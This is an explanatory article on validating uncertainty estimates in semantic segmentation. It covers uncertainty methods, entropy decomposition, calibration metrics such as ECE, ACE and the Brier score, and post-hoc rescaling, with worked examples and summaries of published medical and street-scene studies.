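# Validating uncertainty estimates in semantic segmentation

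## What a segmentation model reports about its own uncertainty

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label to every pixel of an image. In a street photograph, the classes include road, car and pedestrian. In a chest CT scan, there may be only two classes, lung nodule and everything else, and the labels go to voxels, the small cubes that make up a 3D scan. The labels don't show which object a pixel belongs to, so two cars parked bumper to bumper form one region labelled "car". Instance segmentation outlines each car separately, and panoptic segmentation combines the two (Valiuddin, van Sloun and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Probabilistic Image Segmentation*).

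A segmentation network can also estimate how uncertain each label is. These estimates form an uncertainty map, a grid the same size as the input image with one value per pixel. Such maps tend to look convincing, with bright lines along the edges of objects, where anyone would expect doubt, but this doesn't show that the values are right. Testing them requires knowing how they are computed.

### From scores to labels

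For each pixel the network computes one raw score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ of the $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

A pixel with scores of 2 for road, 1 for sidewalk and 0 for grass gets softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label "road". The formula doesn't guarantee that pixels with a 0.67 for road are road 67% of the time. Valiuddin and colleagues write that softmax values in modern networks rarely match the true probabilities. They list the commonly suspected causes as the training objective and regularisation techniques such as weight decay.

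Some newer architectures don't output per-pixel class probabilities directly. Mask2Former, a network for several kinds of segmentation, predicts a fixed number of candidate objects, each with a mask and a set of class probabilities. *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), a large comparison of uncertainty methods built on Mask2Former, recovers per-pixel probabilities by summing the candidates' class probabilities, weighted by their masks.

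To judge the labels one needs a reference segmentation, usually drawn by a person. Counting correct pixels is a poor way to compare the two. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and the nodule covers 100 of them. A model that labels everything as background is right on 99% of pixels and has found nothing. The two standard scores therefore look only at the overlap between the predicted mask $A$ and the reference mask $B$:

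$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Dice score and intersection-over-union (IoU) both run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for perfect agreement. If a nodule covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and the model marks 100 pixels as nodule and gets 80 of them right, the Dice score is 160/200 = 0.8 and the IoU is 80/120 = 0.67, while pixel accuracy is 99.6%. For a single pair of masks, either score determines the other, since Dice = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Medical papers mostly quote Dice, while driving papers mostly quote mean IoU (mIoU), the average over classes. When several experts have outlined the same nodule, researchers commonly average the Dice score over their outlines.

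### One scan, four parts

*VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) divides an uncertainty method into four parts. The division is easiest to see on one of the paper's own images, a 64 × 64 × 64-voxel cube from a chest CT with a nodule in the middle.

The backbone is the network architecture, which for these scans was a 3D U-Net. It compresses the image in stages and then restores it to full resolution, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The prediction model is the procedure for getting one or more sets of class probabilities from the backbone. For example, training five U-Nets and running them all gives each of the 262,144 voxels five probabilities of being nodule. The uncertainty measure is a formula that reduces those five probabilities to one value per voxel, producing the uncertainty map. Aggregation reduces the map to one score for the whole scan, for instance by summing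 its values, so that a hospital can sort its scans from least to most uncertain.

Papers tend to name a method after one of the parts ("we use dropout uncertainty"), although the result depends on all four. Kahl and colleagues object to studies that introduce something new in one part and fix the rest at a single simple setting, because the improvement may then come from a weak choice elsewhere, such as a crude aggregation rule for the competing methods. Smith and Ferrie count eight variables, adding the dataset, the kind of segmentation task, the rule for merging several outputs into one, and what the uncertainty is used for. In their experiments, changing only the dataset or backbone could alter how well the uncertainty estimates worked.

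### Five prediction models

The plain softmax method runs the network once and uses the output probabilities unchanged. It needs no extra computation, so it is the natural baseline, and Smith and Ferrie found it adequate for some purposes.

Dropout disables a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the same image through the network repeatedly, so each pass gives slightly different probabilities. Kahl and colleagues used ten passes with a dropout rate of one half.

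An ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each network processes the image, and the ensemble averages their probabilities to make its prediction and uses their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. A deep sub-ensemble needs less computation because its members share one encoder and differ only in their last layers.

Test-time augmentation varies the image without changing the trained network. The network processes flipped, rescaled or noisy copies, and the method reverses any flip or rescaling before averaging the results. For the lung scans, Kahl and colleagues used all eight combinations of flips, each with and without noise, for a total of sixteen passes per scan.

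Stochastic segmentation networks model the dependence between pixels, which the other methods leave out. Softmax gives each pixel its own probabilities and treats the pixels as independent. It can represent every pixel in a grey strip as 50% road and 50% sidewalk, but not that the strip is either all road or all sidewalk. Sampling a label for each pixel separately therefore produces speckle. In *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (Monteiro, Le Folgoc and colleagues, 2020), the network outputs a joint normal distribution over the logits of all pixels, so each sample is a whole, coherent segmentation.

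The difficulty with this last idea is size. With two logits per voxel, the lung cube has 524,288 logits, and a full table of how each varies with every other would hold about 275 billion entries. Monteiro and colleagues use a low-rank approximation of the covariance,

$$\Sigma = PP^{\top} + D,$$

where $D$ is diagonal and $P$ has only a few columns. With five columns, the setting that Kahl and colleagues chose for these scans, $P$ holds about 2.6 million numbers, and the network can output it as an extra map. The approximation has a price. *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2025) includes a proof that the effective rank grows more slowly than the number of columns, so extra columns buy less variety than one would hope. Its proposed replacement is a generative model that does not fix the rank in advance.

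The methods also differ in running time. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, timed several of them on street scenes, using a network built on the pretrained encoder of SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model. On a data-centre graphics card, one plain pass took 59 milliseconds, test-time augmentation 203, a sub-ensemble with ten output heads 315, and ten dropout passes 656. A car at 50 km/h travels about 80 centimetres in 59 milliseconds and nine metres in 656.

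The calculation of uncertainty from several sets of probabilities for the same pixel does not depend on how those sets were produced. Smith and Ferrie treat all the sampling methods they tested as ensembles in a broad sense and combine them freely. For example, three dropout passes on an image and three on its mirror image make an ensemble of six members.

### Splitting the entropy

The simplest uncertainty measure is one minus the highest class probability, which *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (2025) lists among its options. It disregards how the remaining probability spreads over the other classes. Entropy takes that into account:

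$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log_2 K$, when all classes are equally likely. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both score 0.5 on the simple measure, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

With several members, there are two ways to apply the formula. One can average the members' probabilities first and take the entropy of the average, which gives the predictive entropy. Or one can take each member's entropy first and average those, which gives the expected entropy. The first is never smaller than the second, and the difference between them is the mutual information:

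$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \text{mutual information} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)}_{\text{expected entropy}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $p^{(m)}$ the probabilities from member $m$. Take one pixel, two classes and two members, and write down the probability that each member assigns to "road":

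| Outputs of the two members | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bit | 0.92 bit |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bit | 0.08 bit | 0 |

The top two rows have the same average and the same predictive entropy of one bit, but the entropy comes from different sources. With 0.5 and 0.5, both members assign probabilities that make the two classes equally likely. With 0.99 and 0.01, each member is nearly certain of a different class, so almost all of the entropy is mutual information.

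*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) defines aleatoric uncertainty as noise inherent in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty in the model, which enough data would remove. Expected entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty, mutual information as epistemic uncertainty, and their sum, predictive entropy, as the total. If well-trained members all spread their probability across classes at a blurred border, they have presumably learned that such borders are ambiguous, and more scans of the same sort would not help. If members make confident but conflicting predictions, they have generalized differently where training data is missing, and suitable images could fill the gap.

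The identity is exact, but reading its terms as two kinds of uncertainty is an interpretation. Valiuddin and colleagues stress that the boundary between the two kinds shifts with the model and the setting. A nodule edge that is blurred in a coarse scan may be sharp in a finer one, in which case the ambiguity that seemed irreducible was due to missing information. A single softmax output cannot support the split at all, because with only one prediction the predictive and expected entropies are equal and the mutual information is always zero, however unusual the image.

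The meaning of mutual information also depends on what varies between the members. Kahl and colleagues argue that it is epistemic for test-time augmentation, although two earlier, much-cited papers had claimed that the method captures aleatoric uncertainty. They reason that a network trained with flips learns to give the same answer for a familiar image and its mirror image, so if the answers differ, the image is probably unlike the training data. Their derivation assumes a perfectly trained network, a condition that real networks don't meet. For stochastic segmentation networks, they swap the two terms and treat mutual information as aleatoric, because each draw represents a labelling that some annotator might have produced, and disagreement between draws is therefore a sign of ambiguity. The 0.92 bit in the table would count as epistemic if it came from an ensemble and as aleatoric if it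 came from two draws of a stochastic segmentation network. When Kahl and colleagues tested these assignments, the separation worked on simulated data but not reliably on real images.

The bottom row of the table is dangerous because two members that agree on 0.99 yield almost no uncertainty of either kind, even when the label is wrong. *Invascal* (2026), a paper on segmenting the 3D measurements of laser scanners, compares several training methods on one scene. Two of the methods assigned low uncertainty to an object that they had mislabelled as a motorcycle, while the others assigned visibly more uncertainty to the same object. Changing the formula for the uncertainty measure cannot recover uncertainty that is absent from the class probabilities.

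### Calibration and ranking ability

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the labels it assigns with 70% confidence should be correct. A model ranks its labels well if wrong ones get higher uncertainty than correct ones, whatever the exact values. People often treat calibration and ranking as a single property, "good uncertainty", but two hypothetical models are enough to show the difference.

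Two hypothetical models each classify 90% of pixels correctly. The first has a confidence of 0.9 everywhere. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding mistakes, because wrong pixels have the same confidence as right ones. The second has a confidence of 0.6 on every pixel it gets right and 0.5 on every pixel it gets wrong. It ranks pixels perfectly, since any threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 isolates all the errors. But it is badly calibrated, because its accuracy is 100% at 0.6 and 0% at 0.5, which puts its confidence off by 41 percentage points on average.

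The second model is much easier to repair. Using some images with reference segmentations, one can learn to replace 0.6 with a value near 1 and 0.5 with a value near 0, without changing how the pixels are ranked. No such replacement helps the first model, because it would change every pixel in the same way.

Real networks show a milder version of the same split. On NYUv2, a collection of indoor photographs, Landgraf and colleagues found that their network with plain softmax had the worst calibration of five methods, with an average gap of 16.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Yet its uncertainty was the best at identifying errors, with 81% of the wrong pixels above the median uncertainty of their image. Test-time augmentation cut the calibration gap to 3.0 points, but the share of wrong pixels above the median fell to 77%. Both methods had an mIoU of about 43.6%, so segmentation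 quality probably doesn't explain the difference. Because that mIoU is low, Landgraf and colleagues advise caution with the indoor results.

Systems that hand over doubtful cases need both good ranking and calibration. Suppose software outlines tumours and a radiologist checks the outlines with the lowest confidence. If she has time for one scan in ten, ranking determines whether she sees the bad outlines or a random assortment. The clinic also needs calibrated confidence values to estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked scans, or to set a threshold that keeps their error rate below some limit. A driving system has less time to select which regions of the camera image to rely on. If regions labelled "road" with 0.95 confidence are road only 80% of the time, a planner that balances the chance of an obstacle against the disadvantages of braking will underestimate that chance, even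 if the regions are ranked perfectly.

A score that ranks regions better overall may not be better for choosing which regions to keep. In *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored connected regions of street scenes by their chance of being entirely wrong, meaning that they overlap no reference region of the same class. One score had a higher AUROC, the probability that a failed region scores above a sound one, at 0.842 against 0.838. But when they kept the 90% of regions rated safest by each score, the failure rate was slightly higher for the score with the higher AUROC, at 24.7% against 24.5%. The differences are tiny, and the two measures weight the images differently, so these results don't establish which score is better. They do give a reason not to choose a score by AUROC alone when selecting regions at a fixed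 cut-off.

A validation therefore has several questions to answer, and they call for different evidence:

- Does stated confidence match accuracy, pixel by pixel? One reference segmentation per image is enough to check.
- Do wrong pixels get higher uncertainty than right ones?
- Does the score for a whole image pick out the images with poor segmentations, and which aggregation rule gives the most useful score?
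- Does a supposedly aleatoric measure respond to ambiguity, and a supposedly epistemic one to unfamiliar images? Kahl and colleagues require several annotators per image for the first half of this question and a deliberately shifted set of images for the second.
- Do the answers still hold in a city, a season or a hospital that the training images did not cover?

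## Testing whether confidence matches accuracy, pixel by pixel

The usual test of calibration sorts pixels into groups of similar confidence and measures the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. It uses groups because a single pixel's predicted label is either correct or wrong, which can't show whether a confidence of 0.7 was right.

### Building a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. To make one, an evaluator runs the model on test images that have reference segmentations and records each pixel's confidence (the probability of the winning class) and whether its label matches the reference. The evaluator then sorts the pixels into bins by confidence, such as ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1, and plots the share of correct labels in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. Points below the diagonal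 mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence.

Suppose the test images contain a million pixels. On the 950,000 background pixels, the model has a confidence of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time. On the 50,000 object pixels, it has a confidence of 0.85 but is right only 55% of the time. The reliability diagram has one point on the diagonal and one far below it. It should also show the number of pixels in each bin, because the points alone don't show that the first represents nineteen times as many pixels as the second.

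With only two classes, the winning probability is never below 0.5, so the left half of this diagram stays empty. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole axis by plotting the probability of one class, such as tumour, against the fraction of voxels that are tumour.

### Two ways to average the gaps

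Most papers reduce the diagram to one number. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin's gap by its share of the pixels, while average calibration error (ACE) weights all non-empty bins equally:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|, \qquad \text{ACE} = \frac{1}{M'}\sum_{m:\,n_m>0} \bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of pixels in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of pixels, $M$ is the number of bins and $M'$ is the number of non-empty bins. For the million pixels above, the gaps are 0 and 0.30. The same model therefore has an ECE of 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, which looks excellent, and an ACE of (0 + 0.30)/2 = 0.15, which looks poor.

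ECE averages over all pixels, most of which are background, so it is almost no help in judging how far to trust the outline of a tumour. Kahl and colleagues chose ACE for this reason. Barfoot and colleagues add that in medical scans the less confident predictions often lie at tissue boundaries, where errors matter clinically.

But ACE also has a serious fault, because it gives a nearly empty bin as much weight as a full one. Adding 20 pixels with a confidence of 0.55, 19 of them correct, changes the ECE by less than 0.00001 but raises the ACE from 0.15 to 0.23, because the new bin has a gap of 0.40 and one third of the weight. Small bins can also show gaps by chance. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, the accuracy of 20 independent pixels at confidence 0.55 would typically be off by about 0.1, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent, which can make the gap larger.

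Maximum calibration error is even more sensitive to bins with few pixels, because it uses only the largest gap. A sensible report includes both ECE and ACE next to a diagram with pixel counts, so readers can tell whether a large ACE comes from 50,000 pixels or from 20.

### One model, errors from 0.015 to 0.30

The choice between ECE and ACE is only one of several that change the result. All the values below describe the same million pixels:

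| Calculation | Error |
|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.015 |
| ACE, ten equal-width bins | 0.15 |
| The same two gaps, divided by all ten bins | 0.03 |
| ACE, five equal-width bins | 0.015 |
| Mean gap over ten bins of 100,000 pixels each | 0.015 |
| ECE on the object and 50,000 background pixels | 0.15 |
| ECE on the object alone | 0.30 |

With five bins, the confidences 0.85 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, so ACE no longer shows the contrast it was meant to show. ECE doesn't change here because no bin is underconfident, but it can also fail when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose half the pixels have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.92, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.88. The ECE is 0.10 with ten bins and zero with five. Splitting bins never lowers the ECE, but it adds noise because each bin has fewer pixels.

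The number of bins may matter less for ECE than this suggests. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, varied it from 20 to 50 on their data and found only marginal changes, with the same ranking of methods. The check is worth repeating on new data, since it takes almost no effort.

Bins of equal pixel count avoid the nearly empty bins but bring back the background problem. In the example, the least confident 100,000 pixels are half object and half background, with an overall gap of 0.15, and the other nine bins have no gap. Binning by equal pixel count gives the simplest form of adaptive calibration error, which has the same initials as average calibration error. *CARD* (2026), on calibrating MRI segmentation for unfamiliar scans, uses "ACE" in the adaptive sense. "ACE" values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

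#### Leaving out the background

Restricting the test to the neighbourhood of the object is a more direct remedy. *CARD* evaluates calibration only within the reference mask after dilating it with a 10-pixel kernel. The margin matters because even a perfectly calibrated model can look terrible if the test includes only pixels that truly belong to the object. Suppose a model gives 100 pixels on a blurred edge a 0.3 probability of being nodule, and 30 of them are. It labels all 100 as background with a confidence of 0.7 and is right on 70, so it is well calibrated. Among the 30 true nodule pixels, though, its confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is zero. Including the surrounding pixels reduces this effect. However, the restricted test ignores a confident false tumour on the other side of the brain.

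One can also group pixels by distance from the object's edge, as the boundary-aware error in *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) does.

#### Pooling images or averaging them

The calculation so far pools all pixels, which can hide miscalibration on individual images. For example, a model might have a confidence of 0.8 at every pixel of two equally sized images, but be 90% accurate on one and 70% accurate on the other. Across the pooled pixels, confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is zero. Computing the ECE for each image and then averaging gives 0.10. For equally sized images and fixed bins, the pooled ECE never exceeds the average per-image ECE, because pooling lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

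Pooling measures whether confidence matches accuracy over the whole collection. A radiologist looking at one patient's scan cares more about whether they match in that image. Barfoot and colleagues report both measurements and also plot how the per-image accuracies scatter within each confidence bin. The drawback of measuring per image is again that a bin may hold very few voxels. For this reason, Kirscher and colleagues pool the voxels for ACE, although they compute ECE per image.

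#### Checking every class

Top-label calibration ignores the losing classes. Imagine a strip of pixels where a model gives road 0.8, pedestrian 0.2 and sidewalk 0. Road is correct 80% of the time, so the top-label gap is zero. But if the other 20% are all sidewalk, the model is seeing pedestrians that don't exist. Class-wise ECE repeats the comparison for each class:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_{m,k}}{N}\,\bigl|o_{m,k}-e_{m,k}\bigr|$$

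For each bin, $e_{m,k}$ is the average predicted probability of class $k$ and $o_{m,k}$ is the fraction of pixels that belong to it. In the example, pedestrian and sidewalk each have a gap of 0.2, but the average over 20 classes is only 0.02 because the model correctly gives most classes a probability near zero. One should therefore report the values for the important classes as well as the average. *DA-Cal* (2026), on calibration across domains, computes ECE, Brier score and log loss for each class before averaging, to counter the imbalance between common and rare classes.

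### Binning uncertainty instead of confidence

An uncertainty map may hold entropies or standard deviations, which aren't confidences. Uncertainty calibration error (UCE) sorts pixels by uncertainty and compares the mean uncertainty $\bar u_m$ in each bin with the error rate $\bar e_m$:

$$\text{UCE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar u_m-\bar e_m\bigr|$$

UCE equals ECE when the uncertainty measure is one minus the confidence and the uncertainty bins mirror the confidence bins. Kinakh, Rios-Muñoz and Muñoz-Barrutia (2025) used UCE on microscope images of lung cancer tissue in *Multimodal Posterior Sampling-based Uncertainty in PD-L1 Segmentation from H&E Images*. They trained one network in three cycles, saved copies of it during training and treated the copies as an ensemble. On 218 test images, UCE was 0.1087 for the standard deviation of the copies' outputs and 0.1137 for the entropy.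 In the middle and upper bins, the uncertainty exceeded the error rate.

These numbers are hard to interpret because entropy need not equal an error rate. A calibrated two-class model with a confidence of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, but its entropy is 0.47 bits. Standard deviation can be too low, since it is zero whenever the copies agree, even if they agree on a confidence of 0.6. Kinakh and colleagues suggest that standard deviation may be preferable in later use, but a difference of 0.005 between measures on different scales is weak evidence for that. UCE becomes meaningful once the uncertainty is converted into a predicted error rate.

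### Brier score and log loss

Two other common scores need no bins. With $y_{ik}=1$ if pixel $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, they are:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik}-y_{ik})^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{ik}\ln p_{ik}$$

Log loss is also called negative log-likelihood, or cross-entropy when used as a training loss. Some papers don't divide the Brier score by $K$, which doubles the score for two classes.

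Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules. If pixels with a certain appearance are road 70% of the time, a model gets the best expected score only by giving road a probability of 0.7. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A pixel whose true class gets a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the log loss, about as much as 44 pixels whose true class gets 0.9, while the Brier score of a two-class pixel can't exceed 1.

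Neither score measures calibration alone. To see this, apply the squared error to the top label only, comparing its confidence $c$ with 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{mean of } \bigl(c-\text{acc}(c)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \text{mean of } \text{acc}(c)\bigl(1-\text{acc}(c)\bigr)$$

The squared error between confidence and correctness is the sum of miscalibration and a second term, which is what remains when pixels of equal confidence have mixed outcomes. Consider two hypothetical models that are each right on 90% of pixels. The first has a confidence of 0.9 everywhere and scores 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. The second has a confidence of 0.6 on correct pixels and 0.5 on wrong ones, and scores 0.169 + 0 = 0.169. The first model gets the better score even though its confidence doesn't distinguish correct pixels from wrong ones, while rescaling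 the second model's confidence would bring its error close to zero. A lower Brier score or log loss is therefore an improvement, but it doesn't show whether calibration or the separation of correct from wrong pixels improved. Both scores also average over pixels, so background dominates them, as it does ECE.

### Rescaling the confidence afterwards

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

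$$q = \text{softmax}(a/T)$$

The pixel with logits 2, 1 and 0 originally had probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 with $T=2$, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 with $T=0.5$. The most probable class stays the same, so the segmentation doesn't change. Researchers usually choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled images.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to a score $s$:

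$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha s+\beta)}}$$

The score can be a logit or an uncertainty measure such as mutual information. With a suitable sign for $\alpha$, the curve turns the measure into an estimated probability that the label is correct, without changing the ranking of the pixels.

One temperature can't correct errors that differ across the image. If the million-pixel example has two classes, lowering the object's confidence from 0.85 to 0.55 requires a $T$ of about 8.6. The same $T$ lowers the background's confidence from 0.99 to 0.63, although 99% of those labels are right. Background pixels also dominate the log loss used to choose $T$, so the fitted $T$ will do little to correct the object's confidence. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) tests a temperature that varies across the image. This cut the overall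 ECE by 53%, to 0.0095. The foreground ECE also fell by about half, but only to 0.081.

More flexible methods include vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset, and matrix scaling, which also mixes the logits of different classes. Kirscher and colleagues point out that both can change the winning class and so make the segmentation worse. Their results can also depend on a constant added to all logits, which softmax ignores. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (4, 2) both give the first class a probability of 0.88, but if the second class's logit is multiplied by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.95. In a segmentation network, this constant varies from pixel to pixel. On brain scans, street scenes and aerial photographs, versions that ignored the constant generally had better calibration than matched versions that depended on it.

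#### Fit on other images, and report the raw output

If the rescaling is fitted on the test images, the test measures how well it fits those images rather than how well it works on new ones. In the extreme case, replacing the confidence in each bin with that bin's test-set accuracy makes the ECE zero by construction, even for a very poor model. Fitting a single temperature allows less overfitting than fitting the 420 parameters of matrix scaling with 20 classes, but it still contaminates the test. The data has to be split by image, and in medicine by patient. Holding back random pixels isn't enough, because neighbouring pixels in the same image carry nearly the same information. Conformal methods, which use labelled examples to set limits on errors, also need separate data.

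Kirscher and colleagues use 50 of their held-out images to fit the rescaling, a second group to choose its settings and a third for the test. They repeat this with three random divisions of the images. In their experiments, the calibration results changed little once the fitting set had 25 images, so fitting does not require very many images.

Reporting calibration only after rescaling can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose one network has a raw ECE of 0.02 and another 0.30, and both reach 0.01 after temperature scaling. A table that lists only the scaled values makes them look equal. A hospital that runs the second network without rescaling gets confidence values that are off by 30 percentage points on average. Even with rescaling, the hospital depends on a correction that may stop working when its scanner changes.

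Kahl and colleagues apply Platt scaling to the uncertainty scores before they compute ACE. This suits their purpose because it puts entropies and other measures on a common scale from 0 to 1. But their ACE values therefore describe how well calibrated a measure can become, not how well calibrated the raw output is. A complete report gives the error before and after rescaling and identifies the images used to fit the scaling.

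### Training loss and ensembles: a result from 2019

The training loss can affect calibration before any rescaling. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so if a pixel has a 70% chance of belonging to a class, the best expected score comes from predicting 0.7. The Dice loss rewards overlap with the reference mask. When the mask is large, this overlap score is almost linear in any single pixel's predicted probability, so the best prediction is usually near 0 or 1, which pushes the network towards overconfidence.

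Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this on MRI scans of the brain, heart and prostate. For each task they trained a small 2D U-Net 100 times with each loss, with new random starting weights every time. They compared single networks with ensembles of 50 and with Monte Carlo dropout using 50 passes. They measured calibration on whole scans and also in boxes around the object, with a margin of 8 mm within each slice. These are their ECE values in percent for two of the tasks:

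| Training loss and method | Brain, boxes | Brain, whole scan | Prostate, boxes | Prostate, whole scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, single | 8.11 | 1.06 | 8.08 | 2.15 |
| Cross-entropy, dropout | 13.41 | 2.45 | 5.23 | 1.82 |
| Cross-entropy, ensemble | 3.28 | 0.97 | 4.12 | 2.62 |
| Dice, single | 13.20 | 1.16 | 5.72 | 1.94 |
| Dice, dropout | 8.96 | 1.05 | 5.23 | 1.79 |
| Dice, ensemble | 3.71 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 0.65 |

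The brain columns show the background effect clearly. For single networks, the two losses differ by five percentage points in the boxes but by a tenth of a point over whole scans.

Ensembling helped in every box column and also improved the segmentations, raising the average Dice score for the prostate from 0.88 for a single network trained with Dice loss to 0.90. Five networks were enough for much of the gain, reducing the log loss of Dice-trained networks by about 66% for the prostate, 62% for the brain and 44% for the heart. Dropout was less reliable and made the cross-entropy network for the brain considerably worse.

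The evidence on the training loss is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. According to its text, cross-entropy gave better ECE on all three tasks, but the prostate figures show the reverse. The better loss for the prostate also depends on the metric. For single networks in the boxes, Dice loss gave a better Brier score than cross-entropy (0.11 against 0.25) but a worse log loss (0.74 against 0.40), which a few very confident mistakes could explain. For the heart, the box figures for Dice-trained networks and their ensembles are identical to the brain figures, probably because of a copying error, so they can't be used as evidence. The intervals are also wide. The 8.11% for the brain has a 95% interval from 1.54% to 26.23%.

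The choice between Dice loss and cross-entropy is also dated, because nnU-Net, a widely used medical segmentation system, adds the two together by default. Kirscher and colleagues trained ensembles of five such networks and found that rescaling still improved calibration. The case for ensembles has held up better than any simple rule about which loss to use, but an ensemble's calibration still has to be measured.

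### Size, crops and mistakes: a result from 2022

Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, moved the question to everyday photographs and street scenes. They took five trained models, mostly transformer-based, and computed ECE per image before averaging. On ADE20K, a set of photographs with 150 classes, larger versions of a network called SegFormer had better mIoU but worse calibration. Running Segmenter, another transformer, on copies of the image at six scales and averaging the outputs improved both. The mIoU rose from 0.515 to 0.535 while the ECE fell from 0.086 to 0.078. (The paper prints 0.86 and 0.78, but its own results table puts the same model at 0.087.)

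The paper's claim that larger image crops improve calibration is doubtful, because a caption in the supplement reports the opposite trend for the other models. The paper also concludes that mistakes are the main source of miscalibration, because ECE is much higher among wrong pixels than among correct ones. This doesn't follow, because accuracy among wrong pixels is zero by definition, so their ECE is just their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 everywhere would have an ECE of 0.9 on its wrong pixels and 0.1 on its correct ones.

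Wang and colleagues compared methods for correcting confidence, fitting each one on separate images, 100 for ADE20K and 50 for the driving dataset BDD100K. They also proposed selective scaling, in which a small classifier predicts which pixels are misclassified and a high temperature lowers confidence only for those pixels.

| Model and data | Raw ECE | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of three | Selective scaling |
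|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B5, ADE20K | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.086 |
| Segmenter-L, ADE20K | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| SegFormer-B5, BDD100K | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Segmenter-L, BDD100K | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.031 |

Temperature scaling had almost no effect on ADE20K, which suggests that different parts of an image needed different corrections. Selective scaling did better, but it depends on how many mistakes its classifier detects, and it changes the ranking of pixels by confidence as well as their calibration. The ensembles' weak results don't contradict the medical results, because the ensembles were built differently. Wang and colleagues used three networks, reduced in size so that the ensemble was no more accurate than the single model, while Mehrtash and colleagues used 50 full-size networks. With all of these corrections, errors were still much larger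 when the test images came from a different source.

### Training for calibration, and large pretrained models

More recently, Barfoot and colleagues built calibration into training by adding class-wise ACE to the usual sum of Dice loss and cross-entropy. Training for calibration is easier in segmentation than in image classification, because a single scan supplies enough voxels to fill a reliability diagram at every training step. One version of the loss assigns each voxel to a single bin, while the other splits it between two neighbouring bins so that a small change in probability never makes it jump from one to the next.

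On four sets of heart, abdominal, kidney and brain scans, both versions reduced calibration error. The softer binning reduced it more but often worsened the segmentation, which the hard binning largely preserved. Judging a model by the quantity it was trained on may exaggerate its improvement, and the larger improvements were indeed in ACE and the closely related maximum error. *CARD* guards against this in its own tests. Its methods fit log loss, so it also reports three binned errors that none of them optimised.

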